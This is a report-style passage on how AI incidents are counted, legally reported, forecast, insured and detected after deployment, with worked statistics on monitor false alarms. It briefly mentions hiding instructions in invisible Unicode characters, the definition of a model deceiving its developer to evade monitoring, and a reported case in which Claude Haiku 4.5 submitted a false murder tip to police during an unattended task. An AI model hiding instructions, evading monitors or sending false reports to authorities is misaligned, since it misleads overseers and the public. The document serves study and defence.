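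*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) compared these reports with the AIID's records of self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The AIID's press-based count therefore accounts for about 1.5% (0.123 squared) of the variation in the DMV's official count.

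News reports often come out late, so the researchers also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The highest correlation, at a two-month delay, was 0.199 and still not statistically significant.

They then tested a less demanding use of the data. Public health agencies often can't count the cases of a disease accurately but can still judge whether it is rare, spreading fast or endemic. Abraham and colleagues defined six such phases for AI incidents, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated", and classified each month twice, once from each source. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the agreement achieves:

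κ = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Someone who tried to work out the phase from the AIID alone would have done almost as well by guessing.

The comparison made press coverage look worse than it should have. The AIID series includes some incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas with a human driver supervising, so the two sources partly covered different kinds of incidents. The AIID series also averaged fewer than one incident a month, and with numbers that small, even a random sample of collisions would have tracked the official count only loosely.

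Part of the disagreement over phases was also unavoidable. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The DMV recorded at least one collision in every month, so none of the 46 could match. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched. (The paper gives the length of the overlap as 85 months, but its dates span only 74.) Still, anyone who uses the AIID to track risk from month to month has to work with the same sparse and mixed data, so the result is a reason for caution.

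Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of press-reported incidents by the miles driven. From late 2020 to late 2024, the raw count was flat while the rate per million miles fell. They take this to mean that increased driving kept the count up and that the cars became no more dangerous. That is plausible, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27).

They had more success when they read the reports themselves. They could use the places and companies involved to tell roughly when Waymo and Cruise had expanded in California and when Cruise had stopped. They recommend that panels of experts judge the phase, using the statistics as one input. The suggestion is sensible, but their own reading was not a blind test because they already knew what the DMV's data showed.

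Press records may be even less reliable for language models than for self-driving cars. A collision leaves a damaged car and often a witness, whereas a harmful conversation may leave no trace outside the user's account. A few companies operate self-driving cars under permits, while anyone can download an open language model.

Other differences suggest that press-based counts could be more reliable for generative AI than for self-driving cars. The databases contain many more generative AI incidents, which reduces random noise, and yearly totals may be more reliable than monthly ones. Nobody can check this by repeating the test, because no authority keeps a complete count of harms from language models or of the conversations people have with them. When Abraham and colleagues studied deepfakes, they had to estimate exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked the main open-source tools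 on GitHub. Until somebody finds a better check, a rise in press-based counts is weak evidence that language models are becoming more dangerous.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues try to get around the problem by estimating exposure and harm separately, from whatever public data exist, and comparing two periods. An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period.

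If an authoritative source has measured the harm or the exposure, the analyst uses its figure. Otherwise the analyst combines several partial sources or, if there are none, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst calls the question unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues regard this as a valid finding because it shows where data is needed.

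If the estimates are good enough, the analyst compares the growth in harm with the growth in exposure. A trend is "escalating" if harm per unit of exposure is rising and exposure isn't falling, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per unit isn't, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per unit is rising, and "receding" if both are falling.

The paper's main example concerns conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. The paper estimates that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million were harmful, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million were harmful. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell by a little over 40%. The trend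 is therefore classed as "mitigating", even though the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million.

Both estimates rely heavily on figures from OpenAI. In October 2025 the company reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to their estimate of all US chatbot users in both years. The estimated growth in exposure therefore reflects only growth in the number of users, and would be wrong if people had become more or less likely to discuss suicide with a chatbot.

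To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's evaluations of its models' responses, and estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These percentages come from conversations that OpenAI describes as challenging. A chatbot presumably does better in easier ones, so the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations may be much too high. This affects the estimated trend less, provided that the error was similar in both years. The trend also depends on other companies' chatbots having improved as much as ChatGPT did, which is a big assumption for the companion apps popular with teenagers, who are involved in most of the high-profile cases.

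The finding that chatbots became safer is therefore mostly OpenAI's own test results, weighted by the number of users. The weighting helps show whether the improvement was large enough to offset the growth in use, which the test results alone can't show. The improvement was too small to do so over 2025 as a whole, but on these assumptions harmful conversations became much less common after July, because the rate of undesirable responses fell faster than the number of users grew.

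The incident databases contributed very little to the estimates. A search of AIM found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AIID had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but a few of the 12 described whole patterns of behaviour. Depending on how those entries are read, the 12 represent about 10,000 to 110,000 harms. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases only to set a minimum, since actual harm can't be lower than recorded harm.

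To show how uncertain the classification is, the analysts assumed that the true amount of harm in each year could be anywhere from half to double their estimate, and gave exposure a margin of a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values from these ranges. The classification was "mitigating" in 58.6% of the draws, "unclassifiable" in 31.6% and "escalating" in 9.8%. These percentages depend on the margins, which the analysts chose by judgment.

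The framework works less well for deliberate attacks, and it could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Published user numbers give a rough idea of how much exposure to a chatbot has grown, but for attacks the relevant exposure is the number of attempts, which only the attackers know in full. The framework is therefore least informative about the incidents that matter most for the security of language models.

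### Who has to report what

Mandatory reports could eventually provide better data, as they have for self-driving cars. The main legal duties as of December 2026 are:

| Law | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Formally 2 August 2026, but see below |
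| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, as announced when the governor signed the law | 1 January 2027 |

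*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an incident. The EU's law excludes near misses from its definition of a serious incident, which covers only incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

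California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury. The second is loss of control over a frontier model, resulting in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which requires no actual harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York originally tied its definition to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but later amended its law to use California's definition.

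The starting date of Article 73 is unclear. *Article 73*, on the unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives it as 2 August 2026. But according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the delay doesn't apply to it directly. However, section 1 contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and without those rules it is doubtful that Article 73 obliges anyone to report anything yet.

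In its September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission interprets "serious incident" broadly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on an AI system's incorrect analysis of a medical test. The system's provider would have to report this even though the doctor made the final decision. But in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, the draft limits the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights.

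Most incidents will go uncounted even once all four reporting duties apply. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. Article 55 and the two state laws cover only developers of the most powerful models, so a firm that builds a faulty application on another company's model has no duty to report under them. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specifically for AI incidents as of May 2026.

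The definitions also exclude most successful attacks. As far as anyone has reported, the June 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5 hurt nobody, so it meets neither the EU's definition nor California's. The $200,000 transfer by the Grok-linked bot would not qualify in California either. In the EU, its status would depend on whether the loss counts as serious harm to property and whether Grok's developer knew about it.

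Outsiders may never see the reports that companies do file. Each report goes to an authority that can investigate it, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish the EU's reports, and the state laws don't require public disclosure either.

Securities law fills little of this gap. Companies listed in the US must tell investors about material risks, and Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had disclosed the types of risk involved in 1,901 AI incidents. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed the type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next regular filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. They had disclosed the relevant type of risk in 67% of incidents where a system failed or somebody attacked it, but in only 2% of those where the harm fell on society at large.

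California's rules for self-driving cars were useful to Abraham and colleagues because they require companies to report miles driven as well as collisions. None of the four AI duties requires a developer to publish how many people use its model or how many conversations they have. Even with a complete public list of serious incidents, readers would therefore have to estimate how much each model is used.

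## Attempts to forecast incidents and how they fared

People forecast incidents even without a reliable count of them, because regulators have to decide how many inspectors to hire and insurers have to set prices. Software security forecasters have done similar work for longer and with better data, but their best-known forecast also went badly wrong in 2026.

### What a forecast has to state

A useful forecast names an event, a period and a probability or range, so that others can check it. "AI incidents will increase" is nearly useless because it would be correct whether reports rose by 1% or tenfold. "There is a 90% chance that the AIID will list between 350 and 550 incidents for 2026" is much better. The forecaster should also give the date on which to count them, since the AIID's editors keep adding older incidents.

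A small error may only mean that the quantity was easy to predict. Forecasters therefore compare their method with a naive baseline, such as assuming that this year's growth will repeat. The improvement is called skill:

skill = 1 − (average error of the method ÷ average error of the baseline)

A skill of 0 means that the method did no better than the baseline, and 1 means that it made no errors.

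Ranges also have to be calibrated, meaning the outcome should fall inside a forecaster's 90% ranges about nine times out of ten. Anyone can capture most outcomes with very wide ranges, so narrower ranges are better if they are equally well calibrated. For yes-or-no events, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

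### A forecast from the AI Incident Database

In late 2025, a team at a forecasting hackathon used the AIID to project the number of incidents up to 2030. They fitted a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, to the yearly totals. The basic form of this method assumes that the expected total grows by the same percentage every year, but the team let the growth rate change in 2021, when the totals began to climb faster, and gave recent years more weight. They used a second model to divide each total among seven categories of risk, and random simulations to calculate the 90% ranges.

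The team's central forecast was 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, or growth of about 45% a year. Their range for 2030 was about 1,250 to 2,500, which they described as a 6- to 11-fold rise in five years. They calculated those multiples by dividing by 215, which they call the 2025 figure, but their table lists it as the 2024 total. The rise from their 2025 forecast of 302 would be 4- to 8-fold.

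The team tested the method by forecasting each year from 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years. For their baseline, they took the average of the previous three years and scaled it up by the average recent growth.

| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
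| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model's skill was 1 − 15.7/26.4, or about 41%. All of this advantage came from 2024, as the baseline was closer in the other two years. The baseline was easy to beat in a year of fast growth because a three-year average lags behind. Assuming that the growth from 2022 to 2023 would repeat gives a forecast of about 227 incidents for 2024, an error of 12, which is almost the same as the model's.

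All three outcomes fell inside the model's 90% ranges, but only after the team had adjusted the width of the ranges so that they would. With a narrower setting, the outcome for 2023 fell outside its range. Because the team adjusted and tested the ranges on the same three years, the result is weak evidence that the model is well calibrated. Ranges that contain only 60% of outcomes in the long run will contain three out of three about 22% of the time.

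These one-year ranges were on average about 1.7 times as wide as the number they were meant to predict. The range for 2030 is only about 0.7 times as wide as its central forecast. It is probably much too narrow, because five years ahead should be harder to predict than one.

### The forecast against later records

Stanford's AI Index counted 362 AIID incidents for 2025, so the forecast of 302 was about 17% too low, even though the team already had data for part of the year. Some of the gap arose because the team's data included fewer incidents. Its total for 2024 was 215, compared with 233 in the AI Index, perhaps because the team used only incidents that already had category labels. Corrected for this difference, the forecast was about 10% too low.

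Assuming that the previous year's growth would repeat did at least as well. According to RockCyber, a cybersecurity consultancy, the AI Index reported growth of 56.4% in 2024. The same growth rate would have given a forecast of 364 incidents for 2025, which was almost exactly right. This was partly luck, since the same calculation with the team's own data gives 310.

It is too early to score the forecast of 438 incidents for 2026. The last incident added to the AI Incident Database in January was number 1361, and the latest on its front page in late September was number 1697. The editors had therefore added about 336 in under eight months, a rate of about 525 a year. But many of these incidents happened before 2026. Of the first 122 that Atherton lists for May to July, only 72 have a date in 2026. If that share is typical, the database will contain a little over 300 incidents from 2026 at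 the end of the year, and the editors will add more later. The final total could be above or below 438.

The forecasts for individual categories have even less support, because the team did not compare them with a baseline. For 2025, they expected deliberate misuse to fall from 83 incidents to 76 and the total to rise by 40%, which would cut the category's share from 39% to 25%. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, all part of this category, rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The forecast may have gone wrong because the team's method pulled each category's forecast partly towards an equal share of the total, which lowers the forecast for the largest category.

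### Why a longer trend line is not a forecast of attacks

The team acknowledge that they forecast recorded incidents rather than harm, and they assumed that reporting would stay equally intense. But they also say that one person had compiled half of the reports in the database, so the forecast depends partly on how much time that person will have. Atherton's search through Kosovo's local press, for example, could not have been predicted from a trend line.

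The method also has no inputs for the number of attackers, what they try or how well the defences work, so the forecast would stay the same even if every developer fixed its most serious weaknesses tomorrow. It was poorly suited to predicting an improvement because it included a step that smooths out dips in the totals and can prevent a decline in the first forecast year.

A narrower database removes some of these problems. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) tracks cyberattacks in which attackers reportedly used AI, whether or not anyone attacked a model. It lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI did some of the attack work itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. A forecast that only extrapolated the yearly totals would miss this change. Only 57 of the 289 incidents listed since 2023 have reports from two or more independent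 publishers, so the totals could shift noticeably if one security firm started or stopped writing reports.

Even current AI incidents are hard to measure. At a US government workshop in May 2026, Sean McGregor, who heads the organisation behind the AIID, discussed "nowcasting", or estimating what is happening now from incomplete data. He concluded in his slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), that nowcasting AI incidents is possible "but also super hard".

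### Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

Security teams have a similar problem with ordinary software, because they learn of far more flaws than they can fix at once. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) to help them decide which to fix first. Every day, EPSS estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit each flaw in the public CVE catalog in the next 30 days.

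The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that attackers will try to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. The estimate is based on factors such as the type of flaw, its age, the product affected and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. The model was trained on exploitation attempts detected by sensors on many networks, and the same kind of data can be used to check its forecasts after 30 days. If the scores are calibrated, attackers will try to exploit about 100 of every 1,000 flaws that score 10%. In FIRST's published tests, teams that prioritized flaws by EPSS score could cover most of the exploited ones while fixing far fewer flaws than teams that prioritized by severity.

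EPSS forecasts attacks on known flaws, so it can't score a flaw that nobody has reported. It still forecasts something that matters to security teams, and does so often enough for them to check its accuracy.

### FIRST's forecast for 2026

FIRST also forecasts how many CVEs will appear each year. Its forecast for 2025 was off by only 7.48%, according to DRJ's *FIRST Releases 2026 Vulnerability Report, Projecting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (2026). But the outcome was at the top of the forecast range, Computer Weekly (2026) reported, and FIRST adopted a new method whose range extends further above the central forecast than below it.

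In February 2026, FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% range from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

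With seven weeks of the year left, VulnCheck's figure was inside the range but 69% above the median. To stay inside the range, it could rise by no more than about 364 a day. It had probably been rising faster than that since September, when the total passed 66,000, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). The final total is therefore likely to be near or above the upper limit, even though a range this wide, with an upper limit almost four times the lower one, should rarely miss.

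The 66,000 was itself a revised forecast, which FIRST issued in June. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) explains the calculation behind it. Between January and April, 20,293 CVEs appeared, 46% more than the 13,873 expected. Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, extended the new trend and forecast 65,632 for the year. He expected 5,499 CVEs in August, but Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 10,740.

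The 46% overstates how far the count was running above FIRST's published forecast, because Gamblin compared the count with a forecast of 43,757 for the year, well below the published median of 59,427. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) gives both the 46% and the higher median without explaining that they relate to different forecasts. The large error in the published forecast came later in the year. By April, the count would have been only about 8% above the published median if that forecast had followed the same monthly pattern.

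Changes in how people find and number flaws caused much of the growth. In the first four months, GitHub's CVE count rose from 785 to 4,313, largely because it was assigning CVE numbers to flaws it had already published under its own system. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837. Gamblin attributes the overshoot almost entirely to these two organisations, although their combined increase equals only about two-thirds of it. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck was attributing most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. A forecaster working from past totals had little chance of predicting either change.

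### How many flaws attackers exploited

Exploitation grew more slowly than the number of flaws by some measures but not by others. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at a stable 1.4% or so, which implies that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled along with the total, to about 1,400. But Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited rose by 37% while published flaws rose by 105%. Google counted 141 flaws that had been both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

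These sources use different definitions, and their counts of exploited flaws differ about tenfold, but they all show that the number of published flaws is a poor measure of danger. Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one.

Gamblin tried to forecast the dangerous CVEs separately. He expected GitHub and VulnCheck to publish 10,800 more CVEs between May and December, only 69 of which would be on the government's list or have an EPSS score above 10%. This is partly a forecast of another forecast, since an EPSS score predicts whether a flaw will be exploited and is not evidence that it has been. The forecast is still more useful to a security team than the total, because it estimates how many flaws will need urgent attention.

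### What language models lack

Nobody could build an equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks today. EPSS needs a list of distinct flaws, and forecasters often can't tell whether two jailbreak prompts exploit the same weakness.

Software flaws usually have patches, so forecasters can also estimate how many machines remain exposed to each flaw. They have no comparable estimate for a jailbreak that a new classifier only partly blocks.

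The biggest obstacle to forecasting may be the lack of shared records of exploitation. Many organisations can detect attempts to exploit a software flaw on their own networks and pool what they find, but most jailbreak attempts are visible only in the logs of the company that runs the model. McGregor thinks companies have good commercial reasons to cooperate on security, but he sees a conflict over accidents and malfunctions. Companies need to catalogue these failures to improve their products, but the records can be used against them in a product liability case.

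Developers could start small by agreeing on a list of attack families, reporting each month how many attempts and successes they had detected in each, and letting outsiders forecast the next month's figures. The list would not include attackers' new methods, but forecasters could at least learn whether they can predict the figures for familiar ones.

### Putting a price on AI incidents

Insurers need more than a count of incidents, because they have to know what each one will cost. The basic calculation multiplies the expected number of claims by their average size. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, break it down further:

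expected loss = *P*(failure) × *P*(harm given failure) × average severity of harm

The middle term depends on how much the system can do before a person or another safeguard intervenes. This distinction is helpful because a company can often limit an agent's permissions more easily than it can make the model reliable.

It is hard to find numbers to put into the formula. Srivastava and Sah apply it to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They assume a 90% chance that a failure would lead to harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, and from the loss they infer that the update had a 98% chance of failing. But the formula gives an average over many possible days, and $440 million was the loss on one very bad day. A firm whose updates failed that often probably would not have survived long. The paper presents the case as an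 illustration and leaves estimation from real data to later research.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the insurers' own difficulties. The group includes people from the insurers Generali and QBE and the broker Aon, and researchers at universities and AI companies. They report that most of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent", meaning that it falls under existing cyber or liability policies whose wording doesn't refer to AI and whose premiums don't account for it. Some insurers have started to exclude it.

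Insurers usually enter a new market by offering limited cover and expanding it as claims data accumulate. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for AI agents. They cite evidence that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow roughly 500-fold in three years. Most of the claims an insurer had collected over that time would involve agents very different from the ones it was now insuring.

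Insurers also worry about many customers having losses at once, because three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. Its expected payout is $10 million whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the customers rely on the same model and fail together, it will usually pay nothing but has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. A forecast of the average number of incidents would be the same in both cases.

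Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use test scores as a substitute for claims data, setting prices partly by how well a customer's system performs. They call these scores "quasi-actuarial data" and also want insurers to pool their incident records. Tests can be repeated whenever a system changes, which is an advantage over old claims. But test scores are a sound basis for prices only after someone has matched them with later losses, and the attack success rates described earlier vary greatly with the attacker's budget and the judge.

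Many of these authors would profit from a larger market for AI insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the report predicts that policies covering billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. The prediction has no probability attached, so it would be hard to score. These authors' warnings about poor data are more credible, since an insurer selling AI cover has little to gain from admitting that it can't price it.

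### Totals, categories and events without precedent

Forecasts of yearly totals have had some success one year ahead. The AIID model's errors were between 5% and 19% in its three tests, and FIRST's forecast for 2025 was within 8%. These forecasts worked while people kept finding and recording events in much the same way, and FIRST's failed when that changed. There is not yet good evidence that a statistical model predicts AI incidents better than assuming last year's growth will repeat.

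Predictions about categories have a mixed record. The AI Incident Database (AIID) forecast provides no evidence that they work. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) does well at a related task, predicting which known flaws attackers are most likely to use, because thousands of similar flaws have been exploited before.

None of these methods has a track record of predicting specific incidents of a new kind. Atherton's list for May to July includes a report that attackers used a Meta support bot to take over well-known Instagram accounts. Even a perfect forecast of the year's total number of incidents would not have helped Meta foresee this.

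Forecasters can still make such predictions in a form that others can score. For example, they could give the probability that a company will confirm, before the end of 2027, that a prompt injection caused its AI agent to transfer more than $1 million. A single result would reveal little, because a forecast of 5% is compatible with either outcome. But if a forecaster gave a probability of 5% to each of a hundred unrelated events, about five should happen, and zero or twenty would be strong evidence of poor calibration.

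## Monitoring deployed models when prediction falls short

Forecasters have had little success in predicting new kinds of failure, so developers also need to detect them after deployment. Testers choose their inputs before release, and a forecast based on their results assumes that users will send similar ones. A monitoring system examines the messages that users and attackers send. It can follow a conversation through all its turns, and its logs will contain attacks that no tester thought of. Recognising those attacks among millions of ordinary conversations is the hard part.

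### From a suspicious message to a changed guardrail

Checking every conversation thoroughly would be slow and expensive, so providers combine quick checks with more careful ones. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen everything, slower classifiers that re-examine what the filters flag, and periodic analysis of the logs. Staff use the results, along with reports from users, to decide what to do.

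Fast filters check each message and reply while the user waits, so they can stop a harmful answer before anyone reads it. Because they must work quickly, often from a single message, they can miss a request that is spread over several turns or worded in an unfamiliar way.

The slower classifiers can read the whole conversation and use more computing power because nobody is waiting for the result. By the time they finish, the user may already have the answer, and closing the account won't take it back. If these classifiers receive only the conversations that the filter flagged, they can't find the ones it missed, so the provider also has to give them a random sample of unflagged conversations.

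Log analysis can reveal patterns across many users. Suppose 300 new accounts send the same innocent-looking paragraph in one afternoon. Each conversation might pass every earlier check, but together they suggest that people are sharing a technique. This analysis can't cover conversations the provider didn't store. It also happens after the fact, so if the provider reviews its logs once a month, a new technique can circulate for up to a month before the next review.

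Some harm leaves no sign in the logs. A person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may fall ill a week later, and the provider will hear of it only if the patient, a doctor or a journalist connects the illness to the advice. Sidhu and colleagues point out that detecting such incidents depends entirely on reports from the people affected. User reports help much less with jailbreaks, because an attacker who got the desired answer has no reason to complain.

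In triage, staff separate real incidents from false alarms, judge how serious each incident is and pass it to a team that can deal with it. They may dismiss a real attack or rate it too low to get prompt attention. Investigators need more than the text of the conversation to work out what happened. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies record an agent's actions, its permissions at the time, and any recent changes to the system or its safeguards.

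The developer can then retrain a classifier, remove one of the agent's permissions or roll back to an earlier version of the software. Natanzi and Tang list the inability to roll back a change as a typical weakness of deployed systems. Before relying on a new guardrail, the developer has to test whether it catches variants of the attack and whether it blocks ordinary conversations.

Often no single company has all the information. A model's provider has the text of an agent's conversation but may not know that the agent's payment was fraudulent. The bank knows about the payment but hasn't seen the conversation.

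### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that ten million conversations include 100 attacks, and that a monitor catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations:

| | Attacks | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,989,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

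Of roughly 10,100 alarms, 99 are real, which is just under 1%. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = *sb*/(*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the base rate (the share of conversations that are attacks), *s* is the share of attacks that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags. Raising *s* to 100% would add only one true alarm. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut *f* from 0.1% to about 0.001%.

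If attacks were more common, at one conversation in 100, about 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. A test set in which half of the prompts are attacks is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a company will get after deployment.

Filtering messages individually makes the false-alarm problem worse. If each conversation contains ten messages and a filter has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it will flag about 1% of harmless conversations, or 100,000 out of 10 million.

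### What a second check changes

Suppose a slower classifier rechecks the flagged conversations, keeps 95% of the real attacks and clears 99% of the false alarms. About 94 attacks and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half of the alarms that reach a person are real. At five minutes per alarm, review time falls from about 840 hours to 16, but the system misses five more attacks.

This works only if the filter and the classifier make different mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a novelist's questions about poisoning, for example. If the classifier clears only 80% of the filter's false alarms, 2,000 remain, and fewer than 5% of the alarms that reach a person are real.

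A classifier that reads whole conversations has more evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much this can help. In the example, the odds that a conversation is an attack start at about 1 to 100,000. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by how much more common it is in attacks than in other conversations. Five messages that are each ten times as common in attacks would bring the odds to about even, although none of them would justify an alarm by itself. But this calculation assumes that the messages are independent. A chemistry student's five questions may all have the same innocent explanation, in which case the last four add much less evidence than the first.

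Human reviewers can check things that aren't in the conversation, such as whether a user is an authorised security tester. But they are expensive, and a reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may dismiss the next alarm too quickly. Sidhu and colleagues expect that catching incidents without overloading staff will become harder as AI systems grow.

Review also reduces users' privacy. Without the second classifier, staff in this example would read about 10,000 harmless conversations, some of them very personal, to find 99 attacks. Removing names may not be enough, since other details can identify users. A provider can avoid this problem by not storing conversations, but then it can't analyze logs.

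Providers also have to choose whether to hold every reply until the slower classifier has finished, which makes the product slower for everyone, or send replies immediately and let some harmful ones through.

### What automated monitors miss in practice

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%.

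Monitoring of the AI services was immature. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of service. The AI services had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents reported by monitors, compared with 74 for other services. Users often had to report invalid answers themselves, because monitors that measure errors and delays don't check whether an answer makes sense.

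The 38.3% is a poor estimate for jailbreaks, because most of these incidents were ordinary service failures. Among the serious incidents the researchers studied in detail, about half involved degraded performance, 35.7% failed deployments and 14.5% bad output. Malfunctioning content filters, which let harmful material through or blocked valid requests, accounted for 3.8%.

The percentage also covers only incidents that people or monitors detected. If both missed many, the monitors caught a smaller share of all incidents than the remaining 61.7%.

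In the AI services, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. Both rates are far below the 99% in the worked example, probably because outages are more common than attacks and easier to measure. One monitor raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, but jailbreaks have no equally simple measure. Lowering the 4% threshold would make the monitor more sensitive but also produce more false alarms.

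Incidents in the AI services took 72% longer to resolve on average than those in other services. Engineers dealt with incidents faster when monitors had reported them, partly because automated alerts often link to a troubleshooting guide. They often chose a quick remedy over a full repair. Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code.

One of those code changes made the software delete invisible Unicode characters from users' requests. A language model can process these characters even though people can't see them on the screen, so an attacker could use them to hide instructions.

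### How long detection can take

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and nobody had attacked it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

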